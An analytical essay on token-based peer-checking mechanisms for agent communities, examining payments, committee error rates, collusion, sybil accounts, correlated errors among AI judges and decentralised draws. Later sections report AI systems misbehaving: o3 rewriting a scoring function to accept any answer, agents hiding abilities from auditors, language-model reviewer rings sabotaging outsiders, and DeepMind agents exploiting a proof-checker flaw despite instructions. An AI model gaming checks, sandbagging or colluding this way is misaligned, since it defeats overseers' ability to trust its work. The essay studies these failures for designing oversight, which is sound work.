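A rater who disliked the product expects 0.55 from an honest report and 0.48 from a false one. For a rater who liked it, the figures are 0.64 and 0.58. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, though only because each rater expects the other to be honest.

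The payments must also make trying the product worthwhile. A rater who doesn't try it can expect 0.59 by claiming to have liked it, only about 0.02 less than a rater who tries it and reports honestly. If trying it takes effort worth 0.1, the site has to make all the payments at least four or five times as large. Raters still have an incentive to be honest, because the gain from an honest report grows in the same proportion.

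The method requires an estimate of how often raters like good and poor products, and Miller and colleagues propose estimating this from past ratings. They also warn that a rater who knows something about the other rater's taste may report what fits that taste instead of their own opinion, as an employee might tell the boss what the boss likes to hear. This matters less for norms on Wikipedia, where a violation is whatever most of the community would consider unacceptable. A checker that votes as it expects the community to vote is doing its job, as long as the others form their own opinions.

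### The committee and its payments

Alechina and colleagues adapted peer prediction to sites like Wikipedia by paying in tokens and replacing the single checker with a committee. They assume that each post is either good or bad, and that each checker misjudges it with probability μ. The site draws an even number m of volunteers to vote on each post, and publishes it only if more than half vote that it is acceptable, so a tie means rejection.

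The poster and the checkers then exchange tokens.

| Checker's vote | Committee accepts the post | Committee rejects the post |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | no payment | checker pays the poster 1 token |
| "Unacceptable" | checker pays the poster 1 token | poster pays the checker R tokens |

The reward R depends on b, the probability that a post is bad, and on μ″, the probability that the majority of the other checkers is wrong. The formula of Alechina and colleagues simplifies to

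R = (1 − b)(1 − μ″) / [b(1 − μ″) + (1 − b)μ″].

When the majority is rarely wrong, the reward R is close to (1 − b)/b, where b is the share of posts that are bad. If one post in five is bad, R is about 4 tokens. A checker who votes "unacceptable" without looking then wins 4 tokens on about one post in five and loses 1 token on each of the others, so it roughly breaks even. With the 5-token reward used for violations that a checker could prove, voting this way would be profitable.

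The next table shows what one checker on a committee of ten earns if the other nine check honestly and each checker has a 10% error rate.

| What the checker does | Average tokens per post |
|---|---|
| Checks the post and votes honestly | +0.62 |
| Votes "unacceptable" without looking | −0.0002 |
| Votes "acceptable" without looking | −0.20 |
| Does not volunteer | 0 |

A guesser who always votes "acceptable" pays a token whenever the others reject a post and never receives one. A guesser who always votes "unacceptable" loses bμ″ tokens on average, a very small loss but still worse than staying away. An honest checker earns tokens because it votes "unacceptable" mainly when the others do. Alechina and colleagues put its income at about 1 − b, or 0.8 tokens, which is correct for a checker that never errs. A 10% error rate reduces this to 0.62.

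Once an agent has checked a post, it also does best to report what it found. If it considers the post unacceptable, the post has a 69% chance of being bad, so the agent expects to gain about 2.5 tokens by saying so and to lose 0.7 by voting "acceptable". If it considers the post acceptable, it expects to lose 0.03 tokens by saying so and 0.9 by objecting. Checking and voting honestly is therefore an equilibrium as long as the agent values 0.62 tokens more than the effort α.

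### Three ways to exploit the payments

The calculation for the guesser compares its vote with the majority of the other nine. But Alechina and colleagues' payment rule, as worded, compares it with the committee, which includes the guesser. The guesser's own "unacceptable" vote can then create a tie, causing the rejection that earns it four tokens. This changes its average result from a tiny loss to a gain of about 0.03 tokens per post, for no effort. A designer can prevent this by excluding a checker's own vote when calculating its payment.

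Agents that register again under new names cause a larger problem. Alechina and colleagues allow agents without tokens to serve on committees and go into debt. They expect large debts to be extremely rare and small ones not to be worth registering again to escape. But where registration is easy, an owner could open many accounts, vote "unacceptable" once from each without checking, and keep only the accounts that gain tokens. One account in five would gain four tokens, and the owner would abandon the others with their debts. The average gain would be 0.8 tokens per account, more than an honest check earns.

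The payments also encourage checkers to reject borderline posts. With a reward of four tokens, a checker does better by voting "unacceptable" whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the others will reject the post. An editor who is 75% sure that an article meets the community's standards would therefore do better by voting against it. In the model, each checker sees a post as either good or bad, so this conflict between payment and judgement does not arise. Real editors are sometimes unsure, and the cases that need a committee are often the ones they are unsure about.

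### Ten checkers, or five and five more

Larger committees make fewer mistakes. Alechina and colleagues set a target error rate of 0.05% and say that ten checkers meet it if each errs 10% of the time. Their formula calculates the probability that six or more of the ten are wrong, which is 0.015%. This is the correct error rate for bad posts, which need six wrong votes to be accepted. But a tie rejects a post, so five wrong votes are enough to reject a good one. This happens to 0.16% of good posts, about three times the target.

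Alechina and colleagues also propose a procedure that needs fewer checkers on average. Five agents check the post first, and if at least four agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise five more agents check it, and the post goes up if more than five of the ten accept it. The first five settle about 92% of posts, so the average number of checkers is 5.4, slightly below their estimate of 5.5. They say this procedure also meets the target, but neither of its error rates does.

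| Committee | Bad posts that go up | Good posts rejected | Average number of checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.015% | 0.16% | 10 |
| Five, then five more if needed | 0.056% | 0.17% | 5.4 |
| Eleven | 0.030% | 0.030% | 11 |

An eleventh checker brings both error rates below the target by making ties impossible. For many sites the difference is unimportant, because wrongly rejecting one good article in 600 is a minor nuisance if the author can submit it again.

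The effort of checking limits the size of the committee. If every post needs m checkers, the average agent makes m checks for each post of its own. A post is worth 1 and each check uses up α of that value, so Alechina and colleagues require αm to be less than 1. With α = 0.1, ten checks use up the whole value of a post, and nobody has a reason to take part. Five checkers with five in reserve use up 0.54, which leaves some benefit. The true limit is lower than 1 because the committee rejects a fifth of all posts, so the average post is worth only 0.8 to its author.

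Committees also make sense for fewer norms than single checkers do. When one checker can prove a violation, checking increases total welfare if a bad post does more than 1 + α/b of harm, or 1.5 with the usual values. With a committee, the threshold rises to 1 + mα/b, which is 3.7 for the two-stage procedure and 6 for ten checkers.

Posters also need savings. The author of a bad post owes four tokens to each checker who votes against it, or about 36 tokens with a committee of ten. An agent needs 40 tokens before it can post anything, to be sure it can pay. The sum increases as violations become rarer, and Alechina and colleagues expect them to be fairly rare because agents check their own drafts before submitting them. If one draft in five is bad and authors overlook the problem 10% of the time, b falls to 0.02. The reward is then nearly 50 tokens per checker, and a rejected author would owe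 more than 400 in total. Alechina and colleagues avoided charging posters for violations in their earlier mechanism, and a similar arrangement might be necessary here.

### Deliberate violations without a quota

When agents can misjudge their own posts, some bad posts remain even if everyone tries to comply. These mistakes give checkers something to find, so the system does not have to tolerate deliberate violations for that purpose.

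Alechina and colleagues write γ for the probability that an agent is right about its own post. They keep the committee and its payments but replace b with 1 − γ. Suppose γ is 0.95, the committee meets its target error rate, and a bad post that is published is worth 2 to its author. A post the agent believes to be good is then worth about 0.95 on average, because the committee rejects the 5% that turn out to be bad. A post the agent believes to be bad is worth about 0.10, because it is published only if the agent was mistaken or the committee errs. Agents therefore submit only posts they believe to be good. The site can check every post, and any remaining violations are accidental.

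A malicious agent might do better by choosing posts that are hard to judge. Alechina and colleagues mention this possibility and expect it to complicate the equations without changing the model substantially. But it can greatly increase the error rate. If checkers misjudge a particular kind of bad post 40% of the time, it gets past a committee of ten about 17% of the time, compared with 0.015% for an ordinary bad post. An agent would find this worth trying if it gains more than about six times the value of a good post when the bad one gets through, ignoring the tokens it owes when the committee rejects the post.

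### When everyone approves everything

The main objection to the mechanism is that honest checking is only one of its equilibria. If all the other checkers vote "acceptable" without looking, a checker that objects pays a token and doesn't change the outcome, so it should vote "acceptable" too. Then nobody checks, no tokens change hands and every post is published. Game theorists call this equilibrium uninformative, because the votes no longer depend on the posts. Everyone voting "unacceptable" is another uninformative equilibrium, but then no agent would try to post anything.

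Alechina and colleagues acknowledge both and reply that most agents in such a system want the norm to be enforced correctly. They therefore expect the honest equilibrium to arise in practice. This is plausible for Wikipedia, where many editors volunteer because they care about the articles.

It is less plausible for a site full of advertising programs. If every committee approves everything, each agent gets the full value of its posts, 1 per unit of time. With honest two-stage committees and α = 0.1, it gets 0.8 from its posts and spends 0.54 on checking, which leaves 0.26. Agents that share the harm from bad posts prefer honest committees only if that harm exceeds 3.7 per post. Otherwise, uninformative voting is better for the agents and easier to sustain.

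A designer can at least avoid rewarding uninformative votes. One method asks checkers both to answer and to predict how others will answer. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, and shows that honest answers then maximise the expected score, even for someone who believes they hold a minority view. If checkers predict that 10% will find a post unacceptable and 25% do, an "unacceptable" vote scores well. If everyone votes "acceptable" and everyone predicted it, the answer is no more common than expected and gets no extra score.

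Another method is for the site to reward two checkers for agreeing about the same post, then subtract the rate at which their votes on different posts match. With b = 0.2 and a 10% error rate, two honest checkers agree about the same post 82% of the time and their votes on different posts match about 62% of the time, so their score is 0.20. Two checkers who always vote "acceptable" match every time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

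For this to work, the site has to charge tokens for posting even when nobody objects. In the mechanism of Alechina and colleagues, an agent whose posts always go up never needs tokens, so a score of zero would have no effect on it. The site would also have to prevent checkers from agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose half of all posts are long, and two programs reject exactly those. They always agree on a post they both see but agree only half the time on different posts, so they score 0.5. That is more than twice what honest checkers get, and counting words takes almost no effort. Adding some posts whose status a trusted party already knows would expose such programs, but it would also bring back a central authority.

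Checkers can produce this result without communicating, because programs built in similar ways may react to the same irrelevant features of a post.

### How often AI checkers are wrong

The committee's low error rates depend on how often each checker errs and whether the checkers err independently. Hall and Thompson measured how often five AI auditors erred: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest but instead changed the scoring function to accept any answer. All the auditors recognised this as cheating, but they missed some subtler cases.

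With false alarms held to 5%, even the best auditors missed about a fifth of the agents that hid their abilities. A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on cheating and 71% to 81% for hidden abilities. The hidden-ability cases were largely artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to do badly on purpose and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning, so detection rates may differ for agents that hide their abilities unprompted.

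OpenTools also reports three false alarms for every two real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when it is essential to catch almost every case. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records. A site whose checkers run on such models would need a rule for committee members who decline to vote.

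These figures also show why misses and false alarms need separate error rates. If checkers miss 20% of violations and wrongly object to 5% of good posts, a committee of ten whose members err independently lets through 0.64% of bad posts but rejects only 0.006% of good ones. If four objections were enough to reject a post, both rates would be about 0.1%. Alechina and colleagues use the same rate for both errors to keep the model simple, but say their analysis would work equally well with different rates.

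Individual AI checkers are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well they find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a test on papers with one error each. The lowest price of finding half of the errors fell roughly ninetyfold over the past year. Cheaper checks reduce α and so allow larger committees, but a larger committee helps only if its members make different mistakes.

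### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do. The judges were nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. These people often disagreed with one another, which makes the task a reasonable stand-in for norms that need judgement.

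Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of all nine would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge (71.8%). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

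Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which means that no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same formula to AI agents that audit other agents.

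Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two models from OpenAI. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human raters were more independent. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

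More sophisticated ways of counting the votes did not solve the problem either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that most classical methods assume judges err independently given the correct answer. Kohli tried estimating each judge's typical errors from the votes and giving more accurate judges more weight, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

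The judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone does not make the remaining mistakes independent. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, yet the correlation between the judges' mistakes was even higher, at 0.44.

### What shared mistakes do to a committee

A simple model from reliability engineering, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to auditors, shows the effect on the committee of ten. In the model, a shared weakness sometimes makes all the checkers fail together, and otherwise they err independently. The table compares independent checkers with checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.39.

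| Violations that one checker misses | Committee of ten misses, independent errors | Committee of ten misses, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 0.64% | 8.9% |

With correlated errors, the committee lets through nearly 300 times as many violations as it would with independent errors (first row of the independent column). Adding checkers hardly helps, because almost all the remaining misses are cases in which all the checkers fail together. These numbers depend on the assumption that shared failures affect the whole committee, and on a correlation that Kohli measured for a different task. But even with a much weaker correlation, the committee could not meet the 0.05% target.

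The payments can make the correlation worse. Suppose b is 0.2 and the other nine members of a committee run identical copies of one model, which always vote the same way and are wrong 10% of the time. A tenth checker that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes earns about 0.50 tokens per post. If its owner replaces it with another copy of the common model, it earns about 1.04, because it now shares in the reward even when the committee wrongly rejects a good post. A checker also has to pay a token when it reports a violation that all the others have missed. Owners therefore have a financial reason to use the model most other owners use, and each one who switches removes an independent opinion from the system.

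A site could choose committee members for their differences instead of drawing them at random. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that, in their model, one auditor that shares no components with the agent it checks can be better than any number of auditors that share some. If a post had to pass both the ten similar checkers and one checker with unrelated errors, the share of violations that got through would fall from 4.2% to about 0.4%. The additional checker would wrongly reject about 10% of good posts, so the site would need to allow appeals.

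It is difficult to build checkers whose errors are completely unrelated. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Some cases are so hard that checkers of every kind tend to get them wrong.

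## Can the checking run without a centre, and can a coalition capture it?

When agents earn tokens by checking one another's posts, someone still has to select the checkers and keep the accounts. A centre that does this could favour its friends as easily as one that checks the posts itself. Alechina and colleagues argue that the agents can take over these tasks too.

| Task | How the agents can do it |
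|---|---|
| Keeping the membership list | Every agent keeps a copy, and newcomers announce themselves on a public page |
| Drawing agents to receive a token, check a post or pay a finder | The agents draw lots among themselves |
| Keeping the token accounts | Agents announce every payment publicly, and everyone records it |
| Deciding whether to check a post, when violations are deliberate | The agents count the violations announced so far and draw lots |

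If an agent does not post when its turn comes, or does not pay a finder when it has to, the others assume it has left and delete it from the list.

Some tasks remain centralised. The posting example depends on digital signatures that everyone can trust, and therefore on whoever issues them. Someone also has to announce the threshold k and the rewards, so that agents settle on an equilibrium in which they check. Someone must also be able to carry out the threat to shut the system down if nobody checks.

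### Drawing lots without an umpire

Whoever makes a random draw can rig it, so Alechina and colleagues use a protocol from *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2013). In leader election, the agents in a network have to agree on which of them will be leader. Older protocols typically choose the agent with the highest identity number, but an agent that wants to be chosen can lie about its number. The 2013 protocol works as follows for n agents.

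1. Each agent sends its identity number to all the others.
2. Each agent sends the others the list of identity numbers it has received. If the lists differ, there is no leader.
3. Each agent picks a random number from 0 to n − 1 and sends it to all the others.
4. Everyone adds up the random numbers, divides by n and takes the remainder N. The leader is the agent with the (N + 1)st highest identity number.

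Suppose five volunteers with identity numbers 12, 25, 31, 48 and 70 pick the random numbers 3, 0, 4, 2 and 4. The sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The fourth-highest identity number is 25, so agent 25 checks the post.

The remainder is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. A coalition therefore gains nothing by agreeing on its numbers beforehand, even if it includes every agent but one. If the coalition sends different numbers to different agents, they calculate different leaders and the draw fails.

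This works only if all the agents send their numbers at the same time. If agent 70 waits until it has seen the other four numbers, which add up to 9, it can send a 1 and win. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in the journal version of *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, solve this with cryptography. Each agent first sends its number in a digital sealed envelope, and the agents open the envelopes only when all have arrived. The encryption must also stop an agent from using the others' unopened envelopes to build one that produces the total it wants.

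Without cryptography, agents can split their numbers into shares that reveal nothing until enough agents combine them. This protects the draw only if the coalition contains fewer than half the agents. Abraham and colleagues prove that no protocol can withstand a larger coalition when messages may take any length of time to arrive and agents have unlimited computing power.

The 2013 paper claimed the same limit for networks in which messages travel round a ring. *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (Yifrach and Mansour, 2018) showed that this claim was wrong. Its protocol for rings tolerates coalitions of roughly the square root of n, on the order of 100 agents in a ring of 10,000. The error does not affect the posting site, where every agent can contact every other directly.

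Agents can also use a draw to decide whether to check a post. If κ is 10, ten agents draw lots and the post is checked unless a designated agent wins, which gives the required rate of 1 − 1/κ, or 90%. If κ is 2, only two agents take part, and they could rig the result if both belonged to the poster's coalition. It would be safer to let many agents contribute numbers and skip the check for half of the possible remainders.

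### Who would spoil a draw?

The protocol's only punishment for cheating is that the draw fails, so the theorem assumes that no agent prefers having no leader to having one. This holds for most volunteers, because they want a chance to earn tokens. It fails for the agents that might have to pay a finder, since each would be better off if nobody paid. It also fails for a volunteer whose ally has submitted a bad post, since that volunteer would prefer that no checker be drawn.

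The site could withhold each post until a draw succeeds. Spoiling a draw would then no longer get bad posts through, but any volunteer could hold up a rival's good post, which the equilibrium analysis assumes nobody can do. Drawing again does not help, because the agent that opens its envelope last could keep refusing to open it until a draw gave a result it liked. It would be a better deterrent to delete an agent that spoils a draw from the list, along with its tokens, just like an agent that fails to pay.

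Drawing lots also takes many messages. With 860 volunteers, which is typical for a system of 1,000 agents in the simulations, the third step alone takes about 739,000 messages to choose a single checker. A small group could draw lots for everyone, but its members might all belong to the same coalition.

### Why a coalition gains little

Alechina and colleagues want the mechanism to be both an equilibrium and resilient to coalitions of size s, meaning that no group of up to s agents can gain by changing their strategies together. They consider several things a coalition might try.

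*Falsifying the accounts.* All agents compare their records, and the system stops if any two disagree about a balance. A coalition that lies about its tokens therefore loses use of the site.

On a file-sharing network, members of a coalition could lend one another tokens, and so keep smaller reserves and work less often. The public accounts have no procedure for loans, but a member with tokens could post on behalf of one without, if the members don't mind whose signature is on the post.

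A coalition gains no tokens on average by planting violations, where one member submits a bad post on purpose for another to find. The reward of 1/b tokens is large when b is small, but the checker and the agent who pays the reward are both drawn at random. In a system of 1,000 agents, a coalition of 100 would typically include about 86 of the 860 volunteers and 14 of the 138 agents with enough tokens to pay a finder. It would have a 10% chance of collecting the reward and a 10% chance of having to pay it. The poster also gives up the benefit of a good post. Planting would work only if members could arrange to check each other's posts.

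Coalition members can approve one another's posts without checking them, because posts are signed and a checker can see when an ally has submitted one. Alechina and colleagues consider this in the 2018 journal version of their paper, but not in the 2016 preprint. They put the chance that an ally checks a coalition member's post at (s − 1)/n, which is 0.9% for a coalition of s = 10 in a system of n = 1,000. If this chance is lower than β*, the tolerated rate of bad posts, the site can compensate by checking slightly more often.

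The formula divides by the total number of agents, but the draw includes only volunteers. If 500 agents volunteer and the coalition's members always do, the chance is 9/500, or 1.8%, which is above a β* of 1%.

For larger coalitions, Alechina and colleagues propose that h agents check each post and that all of them must approve it. With a coalition of 50 in 1,000, a single checker is an ally of the poster 4.9% of the time by their formula, but two checkers are both allies only 0.24% of the time. They expect three checkers to be enough in practice. With β* at 1%, three are enough for coalitions of up to 217 agents, about a fifth of the system. But the checkers have to split the reward, so each agent must do three times as many checks to earn the same number of tokens.

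### Agents that want to do damage

These arguments apply to coalitions that want to gain something. An agent may instead want to harm the site, perhaps because its owner runs a rival one. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent can stop the whole system by reporting a false balance.

Their remedy is Byzantine agreement, a family of protocols that let honest agents agree on a record even when others lie. Without cryptography, it works only if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. With three agents, for example, if B tells A that C reported a different balance, A can't tell whether C lied to B or B is misquoting C. If agents sign their reports, B can't misquote C, and the protocols can handle any number of malicious agents. The posting example already assumes signatures, so this stronger protection is available there. Alechina and colleagues think the rest of the mechanism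 would degrade gracefully if some agents were malicious, but they have no proof.

Fake identities weaken both the draws and the one-third limit, because the protocols count accounts, not owners. Abraham and colleagues describe the problem in a ring, where an agent that knows only its neighbours can invent extra agents and take part in the draw on their behalf. They solve it by assuming that every agent knows the total number of agents. On an open site, anyone can raise that number by registering more accounts.

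Owners on Moltbook have an average of ninety accounts each. Four owners with that many would control 36% of the accounts on a site with 1,000. New accounts are also more likely than old ones to volunteer as checkers, because they start without tokens. If an owner registers ninety new accounts and all of them join 860 other volunteers, they make up 9.5% of the pool from which checkers are drawn. Starting new accounts without tokens prevents them from posting for free, but it does not stop them from checking their owner's posts.

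### The odds of capturing a committee

When nobody can prove a violation, a committee of ten votes on each post. Alechina and colleagues give an example with 500 volunteers, ten of whom belong to a coalition. Two or more coalition members end up on the same committee less than 1.5% of the time. The coalition needs six votes to get a bad post accepted, and its chance of getting six seats is about one in 500 million.

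The coalition can also benefit from honest members' mistakes. If each honest member misjudges 10% of posts, a committee without colluders accepts 0.015% of bad posts, one with a single colluder accepts 0.09%, and one with two colluders accepts 0.5%. On average, this coalition gets 0.036% of its bad posts accepted, which is more than twice the usual rate but still below the target of 0.05%. Alechina and colleagues suggest setting a slightly stricter target to allow for such coalitions.

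The next table shows how often a larger coalition wins enough seats on a committee of ten to decide the vote by itself, when there are many volunteers.

| Coalition's share of volunteers | Six seats, enough to accept a post | Five seats, enough to reject one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 17% | 37% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |

Because a tie counts as rejection, blocking other agents' posts is easier than getting bad ones accepted. A coalition with 30% of the volunteers can block about one post in seven, and its members then collect tokens from the poster for voting with the committee.

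A larger committee helps against a coalition with a minority of the volunteers, but not against one with half of them. On a committee of twenty, a coalition with 30% of the volunteers has only a 1.7% chance of winning the eleven seats it needs to accept a post. But when α is 0.1, twenty checks cost twice what a post is worth.

The number of volunteers therefore matters as much as the size of the coalition. Ten colluders are 2% of 500 volunteers but half of 20. Honest agents volunteer only while they have fewer than k tokens, whereas a coalition that wants to control the votes can always volunteer. Issuing more tokens so that fewer agents run out also reduces the number of honest volunteers, which makes committees easier to capture.

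### When checkers can choose what they check

All these odds assume that the draw is random. Academic conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects collusion. It models a machine-learning conference in which every agent is both an author and a reviewer. Four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the 27% with the highest average scores. A reviewer can collude by giving an ally's paper the top score, or sabotage a competitor by reporting a score two levels too low. Each dishonest review has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a two-round ban on submitting.

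The researchers matched the honest version of the model to public statistics. In that version, a second set of reviewers would have changed 27% of decisions, close to the 23% measured at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They then simulated 6,660 conferences with programmed agents that try to get as many papers accepted as possible.

Under random assignment, a large pool of reviewers protects the conference because a colluding member's paper is unlikely to be assigned to an ally. In a pool of 10,000, a member of a ring of 20 has 19 allies among the 9,999 other agents. With 4 reviewers per paper, the expected number of allies reviewing the member's paper is 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.0076, and the chance of getting at least one cannot be higher. An ally's top score changes the decision for only about 31% of papers, so collusion should succeed for about 0.24% of the ring's papers. In the simulations,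 it succeeded for 0.243%.

Bidding removes this protection because allies can ask for the paper instead of relying on luck. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability 10%, the chance that at least one of 19 allies gets the paper is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%, however many other reviewers there are. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that 10,000-reviewer conferences accepted because of collusion.

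| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

To keep a ring of 20 from reaching more than a tenth of its members' papers, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of such bids. Li and colleagues also tested ignoring each paper's highest and lowest scores, a simple partial remedy that removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

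Collusion changed which papers were accepted but hardly affected how well scores reflected quality overall, while sabotage made the scores much less informative. Collusion rings also make sabotage more worthwhile. Pushing out a competitor's paper frees one place, which may go to any rejected paper near the cutoff. A ring of five has five times as many papers that might benefit as a single author has, but the saboteur faces the same risk of an audit.

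The rate of sabotage also depended on the conference's rules. Reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time when the limit on submissions was fixed, and 61% of the time when an author's limit depended on past scores, because a low score then also reduced a competitor's future submissions. Any site that gives well-reviewed agents more privileges and lets competitors write the reviews may create the same incentive.

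### Rings of language models

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences with the language models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents and ten rounds, and most of the conferences that allowed collusion had two fixed rings of five agents. The next table shows the share of sabotage opportunities that reviewers took when the submission limit was fixed.

| Model and goal of ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
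|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, acceptances for the whole ring | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, own acceptances only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, acceptances for the whole ring | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, own acceptances only | 26% | 15% |

Ring members who share a goal have a reason to sabotage outsiders, so the rows in which members cared only about their own papers are more informative. Those members had the same incentives as everyone else but still sabotaged more often. Programmed ring members with the same goal did not (14% for ring members and 17% for others). A calculation based only on payoffs would therefore underestimate how much these rings harm outsiders.

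The size of the effect may depend on the instructions, which offered sabotage as an option and told ring members that they belonged to an informal alliance. Sabotage also did not lower the total quality of the accepted papers in the DeepSeek runs. With a fixed limit, total quality was 8% higher than in the honest runs, possibly because authors submitted more. They chose to submit nothing in 7% of their decisions, compared with 13% in the honest runs.

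### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

Random draws make it unlikely that a coalition controls a decision. Another approach is to divide the decisions so that a small coalition cannot cause harm. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before the harm occurs, the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did afterwards. A system has r-oversight if at least r agents are responsible for each harm that can occur.

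The example has six factories and three lakes. The factories act in order, and each must release its waste into one of two lakes.

| Factories | Possible lakes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A or B |
| 2 and 5 | B or C |
| 3 and 6 | C or A |

Each lake can receive waste from four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent decides for all six factories, it can always prevent this, but nobody else can correct its mistakes.

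Now suppose three agents control two factories each: 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. After the first three releases, either each lake has received one load or one lake has received two. If each has received one, no lake can reach four loads, because only two of the remaining factories can use any one lake. If one lake has received two, its fish die only if both remaining factories on its shore choose it. Different agents control those two factories, and either can save the fish by choosing the other lake. Whenever fish die, therefore, two agents are responsible.

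Two agents can achieve the same result if one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls factories 4 to 6. Each can put one load into each lake, after which no lake can receive more than three loads in total. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if any division of the decisions gives r-oversight, then some division among only r agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

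The proof ranks each point in the process by how close it is to unavoidable harm, which has rank 0. A single decision can lower the rank by at most one, and there is always an option that does not lower it. Agent 1 makes all the decisions at rank 1, agent 2 all those at rank 2, and so on up to r. A process that starts at rank r or higher can reach harm only if each of these agents lowers the rank at least once. Any one of them can prevent the harm by refusing, so r − 1 agents working together cannot cause it.

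Mohsen and Naumov relate this to separation of duty, the security principle that different people should carry out the crucial steps of a process. Their model assumes that agents can see all earlier decisions and recognise the danger without effort. It gives agents the power to prevent harm but no incentive to do so, so a system in which checking takes work would still need something like tokens.

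In the groups of h checkers that Alechina and colleagues propose, any one checker can stop a bad post, so a coalition must control every checker in the group to get one through. Under majority voting in a committee of ten, a coalition needs only six members. If all ten approve a bad post, no single member could have stopped it by voting differently.

Such a veto is safe only if a checker has to prove the violation, as is possible with a copied photograph. If an objection needs no proof, a single competitor can block any post, and honest mistakes add up. Three checkers who each independently misjudge 10% of posts would together reject 27% of the good ones.

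## What happens when AI agents are left to check one another?

The agents in the theory of Alechina and colleagues check posts only when they benefit from doing so. Agents that run on language models may behave differently, because what they do depends on their training and instructions. In 2026, several research groups observed what such agents do when they can see one another's violations.

### A flaw in the proof checker

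In the first of these experiments, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics, not how agents monitor one another. They published the results in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Clark (2026) describes the design in *Import AI 472*. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They could post on a public board, send one another private messages, and read a shared library of every proof the checker accepted.

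The DeepMind agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit. Only the checker enforced this rule, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had proved 37 of the statements, and then one of them found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. The library stored these false proofs alongside the genuine ones, so agents that browsed it for techniques learned to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes the checker had accepted "proofs" of all 34 remaining statements. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

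| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use the flaw and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs without noticing |

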